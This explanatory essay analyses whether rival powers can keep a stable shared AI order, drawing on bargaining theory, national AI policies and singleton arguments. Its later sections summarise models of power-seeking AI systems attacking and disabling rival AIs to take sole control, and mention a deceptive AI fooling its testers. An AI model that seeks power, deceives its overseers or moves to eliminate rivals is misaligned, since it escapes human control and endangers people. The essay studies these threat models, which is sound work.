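# Whether major powers that want different things from AI can keep a shared order stable

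## What a shared AI order among major powers would be

A shared AI order is an arrangement in which several major powers accept common limits on how they build and use the most capable AI, and on whose interests it serves. For example, the United States, China and perhaps the European Union would each like the most powerful systems to obey its own laws, protect its own security and favour its own idea of a good society. Each can insist on this and risk a race, sabotage or war with rivals that want the same for themselves, or it can accept systems that serve it less well and keep the peace. The question is under what conditions such a settlement would last.

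The word "alignment" has two senses here. Engineers use it for the technical problem of making an AI system do what its makers intend. In politics, it refers to the question of whose intentions the system should follow. A government's alignment priorities are what it wants AI systems to value, obey, refuse and protect. Even if engineers solved the technical problem completely, two governments with obedient systems could still disagree over which system should prevail. The technical problem still matters politically, because a government gains little from owning the world's strongest AI if that AI does not follow its instructions.

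Under exclusive alignment, the most powerful AI systems serve only one power's priorities. The no-deal outcome is what a power expects if there is no agreement. A power will accept nothing worse, so a government that expects to win a race will ask for more than one that expects to lose. Each power ranks a compromise outcome below exclusive alignment with itself but above its no-deal outcome.

An arrangement is stable when no member gains by leaving it and when it survives shocks and shifts in power. A treaty can meet the first condition when it is signed and still fail the second five years later. Polarity is the number of great powers in the international system, which is unipolar with one, bipolar with two and multipolar with three or more. Scholars disagree about which number favours peace.

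A shared AI order would exist under what political scientists call anarchy, which means only that no authority stands above states to enforce their agreements. Anarchy creates the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. For example, if a government built an AI system to find security holes in its own networks, its neighbours would notice that the same system could find holes in theirs.

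### Why states miss deals that both prefer

The security dilemma explains why rivals fear each other, but not why they fail to negotiate a settlement. The political scientist James Fearon took up this second question in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and resources, so some peaceful division of the stakes should leave both sides better off than fighting. Fearon wanted to explain why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one.

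His example is two players who must divide $100. Either can go to war instead, at a cost of $20 to each side, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), and neither should accept less. Any whole-dollar split that gives each player between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than war. These splits form the bargaining range, which exists because war costs both players money. For AI, the $30 corresponds to the no-deal outcome, and the range to the possible compromises. The comparison holds only if having no deal really harms both sides. A power that expected to win a race with little loss or risk would leave its rival very little to bargain over.

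Fearon found two main reasons why states fail to reach a settlement within the range. One is private information that leaders have a motive to misstate. If both players in the example feel sure of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of the $100 can satisfy both. Talking may not correct their estimates, because each side can gain by bluffing and disclosure can be dangerous. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not persuade Russia by announcing the quality of its forces, because Russia had no reason to believe the claim, and explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan. A government with an unreleased AI system would face much the same difficulty.

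The other reason is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself now. In Fearon's example, a rising power would gladly promise restraint to avoid being attacked while it is weak, but both it and the declining power know that once it is strong, it will use its strength. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Fearon argues that a Russian promise to stay moderate in the Balkans after that growth would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. On his account, the declining state fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, even if it expects no later attack.

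Robert Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each side has taken what it could secure by force. Suppose that two powers divide a benefit of 100 every year, that war would permanently destroy a fifth of it, and that each side now has an even chance of winning. The declining power can expect 40 a year if it fights today. If its rival's chance of victory will rise to 70 percent next year, the rival can then insist on 56, which leaves 44, so waiting is better. If the chance will rise to 80 percent, the rival can insist on 64, which leaves only 36. A declining power that cares about the long run will then fight now, even if the rival offers it the whole 100 for the year in between. The threshold in this example is a shift of 25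 percentage points. If AI can move the balance of power that far between one round of talks and the next, the bargain will fail even if both sides have goodwill, but it may survive if the same change comes in small steps.

Powell traced two further problems to the same source. An advantage to striking first works like a sudden shift in power, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first. Objects that seem impossible to divide are less of an obstacle than they look, because two states could draw lots for one at the same odds that war would give them, and both would be better off without the damage of war. The obstacle is that the loser of the draw may refuse to hand the object over. This is directly relevant to exclusive alignment, which looks like an all-or-nothing prize.

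He also doubted that better information always brings peace. In the standard models of private information, states that knew everything about each other would never fight. Yet in 1939 Britain became less willing to accommodate Hitler because it had grown more certain of his aims. Likewise, if governments were open about what they want from AI, they could find that their aims are closer than they feared, or further apart.

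Fearon's theory is useful for showing which changes make deals likelier to fail, but it does not predict which particular deal will. Erik Gartzke objected in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so the outbreak of any single war is partly a matter of chance. Fearon had already granted part of this, since anarchy and private information are always present and so cannot by themselves explain why one bargain fails and another holds.

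### A yardstick for when a compromise holds

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a simple model for comparing those changes. Two players choose each period whether to cooperate or cheat. Cheating is the best choice in any single period, but the other player may retaliate later. The numbers that follow are illustrative and don't measure anything about real governments.

Suppose that in each period a power gets T = 10 from exclusive alignment, R = 6 from the compromise, and P = 2 from no deal. A power that cheats gets T for one period, until its rival finds out. The deal then collapses, and both powers get P in every later period.

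Whether a player gains by cheating depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much the next period counts relative to the present one. *Chapter 14*, a set of notes from Northwestern University's mathematics department, describes it as a measure of how impatient a player is for rewards. At 0.9, a benefit next period counts for nine-tenths of the same benefit today.

Write the discount factor as δ. Keeping the deal is worth 6 + 6δ + 6δ² and so on, which adds up to 6/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ). The deal is at least as good when

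δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5.

The cheater gains 4 once and loses 4 in every later period, and at a discount factor of 0.5 those later losses add up to exactly 4.

Endless punishment is a harsh assumption, and milder penalties require more patience. *Chapter 14* works through a game in which the gain from cheating once also equals the loss from one period of punishment. If the injured side retaliates for two periods and then cooperates again, the discount factor must be at least about 0.62 to deter cheating.

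The length of a period also matters, because it is the time a cheat has before the other side reacts. Suppose a government values next year at 0.8 times this year. If its rival would need four years to discover a secret project, the discount factor per period is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and the deal fails. If discovery takes six months, the factor is about 0.89 and the deal holds comfortably. This is the clearest reason for verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement.

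So far the injured power has always been able to retaliate. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Repeated interaction can't keep the peace between them, however much they care about the future, because the victim may not survive to retaliate. The AI equivalent of shooting the other in the back is gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others.

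Let q be the chance that cheating wins T for good. With the remaining chance, 1 − q, the cheat gets T once and P thereafter, as before. A very patient power hardly notices the single good period, so it compares 6 a period for certain with a gamble between 10 for ever and 2 for ever. It keeps the deal only when

q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P) = (6 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.5.

If the power's chance of decisive success is above 50%, it will leave the deal however patient it is. For less patient powers, the two conditions combine into one, δ(1 − q) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), so a chance of winning outright has the same effect as caring less about the future. At a discount factor of 0.9, the limit on q falls to about 0.44.

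Changing one value at a time shows how far each can move the result.

| Case | Least discount factor if cheating is never decisive | Highest q that a very patient power resists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values (T = 10, R = 6, P = 2) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Better compromise (R = 8) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Disastrous no deal (P = −10) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Larger prize (T = 20) | 0.78 | 0.22 |

Governments therefore have four levers. One is to raise the value of the compromise, for instance by giving each side more of what it cares about most. Guarding the deal lowers that value because it takes money and effort. Powell argues that a state may prefer to fight when deterring its rival forever costs more than trying to remove the threat. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. The compromise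 is also worth less to a power that cares about relative gains, meaning how far it moves ahead of its rivals rather than how much better off it is.

The harm from having no deal looks like the strongest lever in the table, but the injured power has to carry out a punishment that hurts it as well. If no deal is a catastrophe, that power might rather tolerate being cheated, and a cheat who expects this has little to fear. The gain from cheating is smaller if exclusive alignment turns out to be worth less than it seems, most obviously because the winner cannot control the systems it has won with. The last lever is the chance that cheating is decisive. What governments believe about that chance matters as much as the chance itself, because a government that wrongly thinks it is one secret project away from permanent dominance will act on that belief.

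The yardstick assumes that each power trusts the other to cooperate until someone cheats. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) considers a player who sees an even chance that the other will cheat from the start. The patience required is then strictly higher, and it also depends on the cheated side's loss, which the formulas above leave out. With the starting values, the required discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.6 if the victim is left with 0 for one period, and to 0.8 if the victim is left with −10. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor, 2010) gives the standard result that the threat of permanent retaliation sustains cooperation only if every player's discount factor clears the threshold, so cooperation depends on the least patient power.

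A larger omission is how the powers reach a deal in the first place. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that states must agree on a deal before they can enforce it, and that the repeated prisoner's dilemma models only enforcement. Patience makes a deal easier to keep, but it also gives each side more reason to hold out for good terms, because the terms will bind for longer. The expectation that an AI agreement would last for generations might therefore make it very hard to negotiate as well as very hard to break.

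## What the major powers want from AI and where they differ

In a negotiation over AI, each government would insist on something different. Their strategies, executive orders and speeches show roughly what each would insist on, though a published priority may also be a bluff of the kind Fearon described.

### The United States

The Trump administration wants the United States to lead in AI and stay ahead. It explained how in its *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. In the foreword, quoted by Computer Weekly, President Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan recommends that federal agencies remove regulations that slow private developers, keep advanced chips from adversaries, and use tariffs and trade rules against allies who sell what the United States withholds. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* notes that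 these are only proposals, but Trump signed three orders to carry out some of them when the plan was released.

The administration also wants AI to carry American values abroad. It favours open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, because it expects some to become world standards in business and research. It wants the leading ones to be based on American values. It also wants American diplomats to argue in international bodies for rules that promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence.

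One of the three orders, the White House's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), deals with the values of the models that the government uses. It lets federal agencies buy only large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find them. A developer can meet the second principle by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions. The order does not bind private buyers, and it allows exceptions for national security systems.

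The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as a leading example of ideology in AI, and critics doubt that a rule with such a target is neutral. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America’s AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025), Mason Kortz of Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic noted that AI models show bias in every political direction, and the magazine described the policy as disguised censorship. Axios, in *Trump's AI Action Plan gives AI industry lots to smile about* (2025), warned that other governments might follow and require models to conform to their own political positions. The disclosure option makes the order milder than this criticism suggests, but the order still states alignment priorities.

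On 19 November 2026 Trump spoke in Shenzhen to leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum. He said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would control or stifle "SI", his abbreviation for superintelligence, which his government now uses to mean advanced AI in general. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

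He objects more to control by others than to control itself. MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown, described in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* how American authorities already use export controls to decide which American models are open to the public, which are limited to approved users, and which are available to nobody. He called this, in effect, a licensing regime. Washington might therefore accept an agreement that left such decisions to American authorities, though it would not accept an international regulator.

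### China

President Xi (2026) set out China's aims in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He said that AI must always remain under human control, and he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also wanted countries to share open-source AI and help poorer countries catch up, under the slogan "AI for all". China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes over five years and supply 30 countries with an AI system for weather warnings. Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he objected to governments that stretch the idea of national security too far, a complaint obviously aimed at American chip controls.

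"Control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the speech. The speech also contained Xi's first known mention of "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI. Arcesati thought it unclear whether Chinese leaders worry, as many AI safety researchers do, about systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a real but modest change. She said Chinese officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while China's models lagged, and now take it more seriously because those models are close to the frontier.

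Political control is the best established of these meanings. Chinese regulations require AI systems to uphold "core socialist values". *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) interprets these as the Communist Party's view of history and morality. The regulations go much further than the American order because they govern what companies may offer to the public, not just what the state buys.

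Open source serves China's interests as well as the ideals in Xi's speech. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China told DigiChina that free models give China a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology. But she also said that rising training costs tempt companies to charge for closed models, and that more powerful models are more dangerous to release. MacCarthy reported in July that China was already moving towards keeping its most capable models closed, so open source may not remain a priority.

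Xi was less ambitious about AI in Shenzhen than he had been in Shanghai. His remarks to the APEC leaders, *Building an Asia-Pacific Community and Writing a New Chapter* (2026), contained only a short passage on AI, in which he asked for an open environment for innovation and broad use of the technology. He did not press for global rules, so he and Trump disagreed less openly there than Trump's speech alone would suggest.

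### The European Union, India, Russia and the Gulf states

The European Union's priorities are fundamental rights and a common market. Its AI Act of 2024 is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights while giving companies, including foreign companies that sell there, one set of rules in all member states. A European government could accept American or Chinese leadership in AI more easily than a demand to stop regulating what enters its own market. Trump's rejection of foreign regulation of American companies comes close to such a demand.

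India is one of the largest users of AI but has trouble getting the most advanced technology. The Daily Jagran (2026) reported that the government set aside 10,372 crore rupees (about 104 billion rupees) in 2024 for computing capacity, data, models and training. India supports international cooperation on safety, but it prefers rules that countries can adapt to local needs over strict, uniform ones.

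Russia says it is concerned about depending on other countries for AI. In 2023 President Vladimir Putin complained that Western models often ignore Russian culture and said that Russia could not accept a foreign monopoly in such systems. If this is its priority, Russia has little reason to prefer a settlement between the United States and China to a race between them, unless the settlement leaves Russia free to build its own models.

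The Gulf states have money and energy and want to become centres of AI computing. On 15 November 2026, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined India, the United States and six other countries in a declaration on secure technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Three days later, AFP reported in The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* that new American rules would also restrict Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centres in third countries. Such rules take customers away from any state that wants to sell computing power to both sides.

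### Which differences reach across borders

The major powers differ on what content AI models may produce domestically, who should have the most advanced AI, how much risk is acceptable, and military use. They need an agreement only where one government's choice harms another.

Rules about what models may say at home do the least damage abroad. If a Chinese chatbot refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests with a user in Wuhan, the user loses something, but no other state becomes less secure. When people in other countries use the model, the rules affect them too. MacCarthy listed Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies that use Chinese models, and he cited an analyst's report that Chinese open models make up more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Both governments hope for more foreign users, so neither is seeking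 control only at home.

Governments may also disagree about which territory counts as their own. Taiwan is building a language model from its own government data, the languages of its ethnic minorities and text in traditional Chinese characters, partly to depend less on Chinese models. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina found it hard to imagine that Beijing would support this project, despite what Xi says about respecting other cultures.

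The frontier is a harder case because two countries cannot both be ahead. American chip controls are meant to slow Chinese development, so the harm to China is deliberate, even if Washington regards the policy as self-defence. Other countries can be harmed too. MacCarthy argued that it will be hard to persuade them to rely on American models alone now that they know Washington can cut off access through export controls. The harm a lead does depends on its size, because a rival can recover from being a few months behind but not from another country's decisive strategic advantage.

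When a government accepts a risk from AI, it exposes other countries to that risk too, because a model that helps someone design a pathogen or break into a power grid can do damage anywhere, as can a system that its makers no longer control. Xi speaks more cautiously about AI than Trump does, but China's policies are not consistently more cautious than America's. China's policy of sharing models also spreads any dangers they contain, because a company cannot recall the copies of an open-weight model once it is released. The American plan calls for officials to test frontier models for cyber and biological dangers and to fund research into why models behave as they do. MacCarthy proposed common tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and Lu considered AI safety one of the few subjects on which American and Chinese interests may overlap.

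Military use of AI inherently affects other states. If AI lets one side's commanders act faster, the other side has a reason to rely on it too, which is the security dilemma again. The public documents contain little about military use. The European law excludes military systems, the American order on neutrality lets officials exempt national security systems, and Xi did not discuss weapons in Shanghai. Still, the two largest powers have stated similar positions. After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

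### Do American and Chinese models behave differently?

The powers in these disputes assume that a model reflects the country that made it. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested how seven models make foreign policy choices. Experts wrote 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalating disputes, intervening abroad, cooperating with other states and managing alliances. Each gave the model two or three actions to choose from. In a dispute, for example, the options could be a peaceful response, a threat or show of force, and an attack. The researchers then varied the countries named in the scenarios, which produced 66,473 questions.

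Five of the models came from American companies, one was French and one, Qwen2 72B, was Chinese. Qwen2 recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but so did two other American models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of the two Llama models. The models varied most on escalation and intervention. All of them showed some bias depending on the country named, and they often recommended milder action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. American and Chinese models shared this tendency, so deliberate national policy is unlikely to explain it.

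The test included only one Chinese model, which is too few to show how Chinese models behave in general, and developers have since replaced all seven models tested. But the test shows that differences between companies in one country can be as large as differences between countries.

Chinese and American models differ more clearly on subjects that the Chinese state censors. The Action Plan assigned the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to check Chinese models for party talking points. In September 2025 the centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as the American models it tested. The centre works for one of the rivals, but one would expect this finding given China's content rules. Together with the work of Jensen and colleagues, it suggests that a government can shape what a model says about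 particular subjects without giving it a recognisable national approach to diplomacy.

### Three accounts of how AI's values get decided

Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, distinguishes three beliefs about how competition between the United States and China will determine AI's values. People in policy debates often leave these beliefs unstated, and each implies a different strategy.

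On the first account, the country that masters AI first could spread its values around the world, as Britain spread its law, language and institutions through its industrial strength. Its government would then need to develop AI quickly but would not need a policy on values. Drexel doubts this because it requires a breakthrough that the rival cannot soon copy, and Chinese laboratories tend to trail American ones by months. In 1945, many of the people who built the atomic bomb expected a lasting American advantage, but the American monopoly ended after four years.

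According to the second account, values spread through the tools that people use. A country gains influence when its models and platforms become the ordinary choice in foreign schools, offices and ministries. Drexel thinks China has pursued this more deliberately than the United States. But he notes that American engineers designed the internet to be open and decentralised, and China still turned its own part of it into a tool for censorship and surveillance. He concludes that a country must keep working to preserve the values in its technology. The example also suggests that a determined government can remove values it dislikes from foreign technology, in which case exported models would be less of a threat than both sides fear.

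The third account is that the powers will settle the matter through the rules they negotiate. Nobody in 1945 could have predicted the later treaties on nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons, or their inspections. Drexel expects the country that drafts such rules to benefit most. Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, for example, prepared the way for the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also improved America's reputation and drew the Soviet Union into an expensive contest to build reactors abroad.

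Drexel considers his three strategies compatible, and he wants Washington to focus less on the first. He still aims to help the United States prevail, so he values diplomacy partly as a way to beat China. None of the strategies is designed to reach a compromise for its own sake, though the third could produce one.

How hard a compromise would be depends on which of these accounts is right. If values follow victory, exclusive alignment is a very large prize, and by the yardstick from the previous section, governments would be tempted to cheat. If values spread through tools, influence shifts one customer at a time, and under Powell's theory a bargain can survive such small shifts. If diplomacy decides which values spread, governments will fight over the wording of any agreement because the wording is what they are competing for. Chinese models grew more popular among American companies while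 American laboratories held the lead, which counts against the first account, although a much larger lead could still prove it right.

### Does a country have priorities at all?

Firms, ministries and citizens within the United States and within China want different things from AI, so it is misleading to treat either country as having a single aim. American companies save money by using Chinese models that the Defense Department bans from its systems. Several American states have passed AI safety laws, while the federal plan would steer money away from states whose rules the federal government considers burdensome. In China, the state wants to spread open models, but the companies that train them need revenue. The Cyberspace Administration and the economic planning commission issued separate initiatives around the time of the Shanghai conference, one on governing AI agents and the other on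 development. Chinese researchers have also used foreign proxies to access American models, and the authorities have mostly tolerated it.

Splits within a country are a good reason to distrust any tidy list of national priorities, but governments still matter most for a shared order because they sign the agreements, issue the export licences, and can stop a company from releasing a model. These splits affect which agreements a government will accept. A company that depends on foreign models has a reason to lobby for any deal that keeps them available, which gives its government more domestic reason to compromise. A chip company that loses sales to export controls has a similar interest.

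Political splits within a country also make its promises harder to believe. An election can change a government's priorities, as when Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI soon after taking office. A Chinese negotiator would have to consider whether the next president might withdraw from an agreement Trump had signed.

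## The view that one power will prevail

Some analysts think the first country whose AI systems can do AI research will pull so far ahead that it can dictate terms to everyone else, and that any agreement signed before then will lapse. If they are right, there is little point in designing a shared AI order.

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) gave this outcome its usual name. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. Bostrom thought one would more likely than not form eventually. Human societies have grown from bands into chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations, and a single world authority would continue the trend. A singleton could also appear suddenly if one group gained a decisive lead in AI and used it to stop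 others from catching up. With good enough surveillance, it might then last indefinitely.

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic and a moral code that everyone adopts and enforces, so a singleton need not be an empire. A treaty on AI that no member could break would also come close to being one, which means his hypothesis could come true because the powers had settled their differences. The threat to a shared order comes from the narrower possibility that one power will reach the top alone and impose exclusive alignment.

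### How a small lead could become decisive

The argument starts with the work of building AI, in which engineers write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. If AI systems take over much of this work, each generation helps to build the next one faster. Researchers call the runaway version of this process an intelligence explosion.

When AI progresses faster, the same lead in time gives a larger advantage in capability. Suppose one country is always six months ahead of another on the same path. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If research speeds up until capability doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable.

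*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade unless countries agree to slow down. At that pace, a lead of seven months would equal almost six years of ordinary progress.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this reasoning to war in a series of essays in 2024. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his view that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because a few months might separate AI of roughly human ability from AI far beyond it. He expected the leader's military advantage to hold even against nuclear deterrents. The leader's AI might, for instance, find a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or design an impenetrable missile defence.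 The leader might also prevail without attacking, if its automated laboratories and factories grew so fast that other countries fell too far behind to refuse its terms.

The leader would then no longer need to keep its promises to share power. This is Fearon's commitment problem with an enormous shift in power.

### Would one leader be safer than many?

Many people who expect one power to prevail also want that outcome, provided the right power wins. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this position carefully and argues against it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries building AGI before authoritarian ones do.

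The safety argument is mostly that a developer with a large lead has more time to be careful. Developers in a close race will be tempted to skip a test that might delay them by a month, while one that is a year ahead can stop to fix a dangerous system and keep its lead. A single leader could also restrict AI that helps people make pathogens or break into power grids, which is much harder when several rivals are releasing models. Bostrom listed avoiding dangerous arms races first among the advantages of a singleton.

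But a country has to race to get such a lead, and it may cut the same corners. The leading country must also be responsible and stay that way. When a state goes bad today, its people can leave, other states can overtake it, and its citizens can see better examples abroad. Bostrom warned that none of these protections would work under a bad singleton.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which funds research on AI safety and neurotechnology, adds that supreme power would attract the people most ruthless in pursuing it. It also argues that one organisation would test its systems less thoroughly than many competitors would, so a deceptive AI could fool it more easily. The post grants that having many AI powers would also be dangerous, because cheap weapons could spread and attempts at takeover could be constant. Its most serious objection to a single power is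 that if one project's takeover looks credible, rivals with nuclear weapons may attack before it succeeds.

### When one AI power survives and when several do

In their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the conditions under which one AI power would eliminate the rest. The actors in their model are AI systems that seek power for themselves, so the results apply only loosely to governments.

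The basic model has two systems. One begins its rise first, and the delay before the other begins is the lag time. The leader prepares an attack while the follower prepares a defence, and the attack permanently disables the follower if its defence isn't ready. The leader ends up alone when

attack time < lag time + defence time.

The time each system takes to become powerful is the same for both in the model, so it cancels out of the formula. Because the follower starts later, it loses if it defends only as fast as the leader attacks.

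In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's illustrative cases, the average lag is 60 days, an attack takes 6 days to prepare and a defence takes 3, and the leader almost certainly ends up alone. If the average lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30, with defence still at 3, the leader's chance of ending up alone falls to about 0.3 percent. Scarce resources also help the follower. If an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, the leader wins by one day. If a shortage of computing power makes both preparations take 50 percent longer, the follower's defence is ready on day 126, before the attack is ready on day 150.

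Some proponents of this view lean towards expecting a single power to survive. In cybersecurity, an attacker with a modest budget needs only one flaw, while the defender has to find most of them, although heavy spending may favour the defender. They calculate that someone who expected the lag between powers to last months, and attacks and defences to take days, might put the chance of a single survivor at 92 percent or more.

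If the systems can instead decide whether an attack is worth the risk, having more rivals discourages attack, because the attacker must split its resources to defeat every one of them, and a failed attack may bring punishment from all the others. Doubt about who is ahead also discourages attack, since a system that is actually second could be destroyed while it prepares to strike. Fearon treats ignorance of relative strength as a cause of war, but the two sides in his example each felt sure of victory, whereas these systems allow for the possibility that they are behind. Uncertainty about a rival's AI could therefore make governments more cautious or bolder, depending on how confident they already are.

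Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that none of these systems can bargain. Drawing on Fearon's own reasoning, they argue that the follower gains nothing by conceding to a leader that will still profit from attacking afterwards. They accept that large gains from trade might change this. The assumption matters a great deal for governments, because a model without bargaining cannot show that a compromise is impossible.

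### The ten-percent thought experiment

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it quite likely that only one AI power will survive, but they believe that several would be safer for humanity. In their example, each new AI system has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a one-in-ten chance of a friendly ruler. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and these could protect people by joining coalitions, as small states do.

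How good that is depends on how many allies humanity needs. If ten systems survive and one ally is enough, the chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If humanity needs two allies, the chance is about 26 percent. If it needs a majority of the ten, the chance is roughly 1 in 7,000, and humanity would have a far better chance under a single ruler.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that a war among AI systems could also kill people who had no part in it. If one ally is enough, ten systems remain the better choice until the chance of a fatal war reaches about 85 percent. If two allies are needed, that threshold falls to about 62 percent.

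These figures hold only if the systems are independent, which is optimistic because developers copy each other's methods. If all ten systems shared the same flaw, either all or none of them would be aligned. The chance of having an ally would fall back to 10 percent, and the danger of war would remain. More varied systems would reduce this problem, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that developers might find it harder to align all of them with the same technique.

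The same reasoning applies to governments if "aligned" means aligned with their own state. A country with little chance of winning outright should prefer a world with several AI powers, but a country that expects to win has much less reason to.

### How large is the American lead?

The American lead is largest in computing power. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's performance in GPU clusters, the linked processors that train and run AI, and China had 15 percent, according to Adam Segal's Council on Foreign Relations essay *The AI Balance of Power*. American companies also have far more money, with $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States, according to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. The same summary lists 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones. Segal's figures for 2024 were 40 and 15, so China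 has narrowed that gap.

The American lead in the models themselves is much smaller. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and no Chinese model took first place. In spring 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, was about eight months behind.

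Other measures suggest near parity. Business Today (2026) quoted the Stanford report's conclusion that the performance gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). The tests came from Arena, which ranks models by users' votes.

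Kimi K3 did much worse at breaking into computers. British and American government institutes jointly tested it on offensive cyber tasks and found it well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. One possible explanation is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. This may be a cheap way to copy everyday skills, but not the stronger model's ability on the hardest problems. The finding is less certain than it sounds, because CAISI, the American institute, based its estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability on one benchmark of 41 tasks.

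These results are compatible if China is close behind in ordinary use and further behind on difficult tasks. Difficult tasks matter more here, since a country would need AI that can do them to disarm a rival. A gap of several months is a reasonable estimate for the middle of 2026, but it covers only models that outsiders can test, so these measures would miss a much stronger system that a company kept to itself.

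### Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

A gap of several months becomes dangerous mainly if AI research starts to accelerate itself. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this may already be visible in 2026, because AI coding agents now do a crucial part of AI engineering.

Epoch AI has found that the best score on its index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. A new method can therefore raise the pace sharply, but a strong feedback loop should make the line curve upwards, and so far it hasn't. This is evidence against a runaway process up to now, but weaker evidence about the future, partly because nobody knows how much real-world power an extra point on the index represents.

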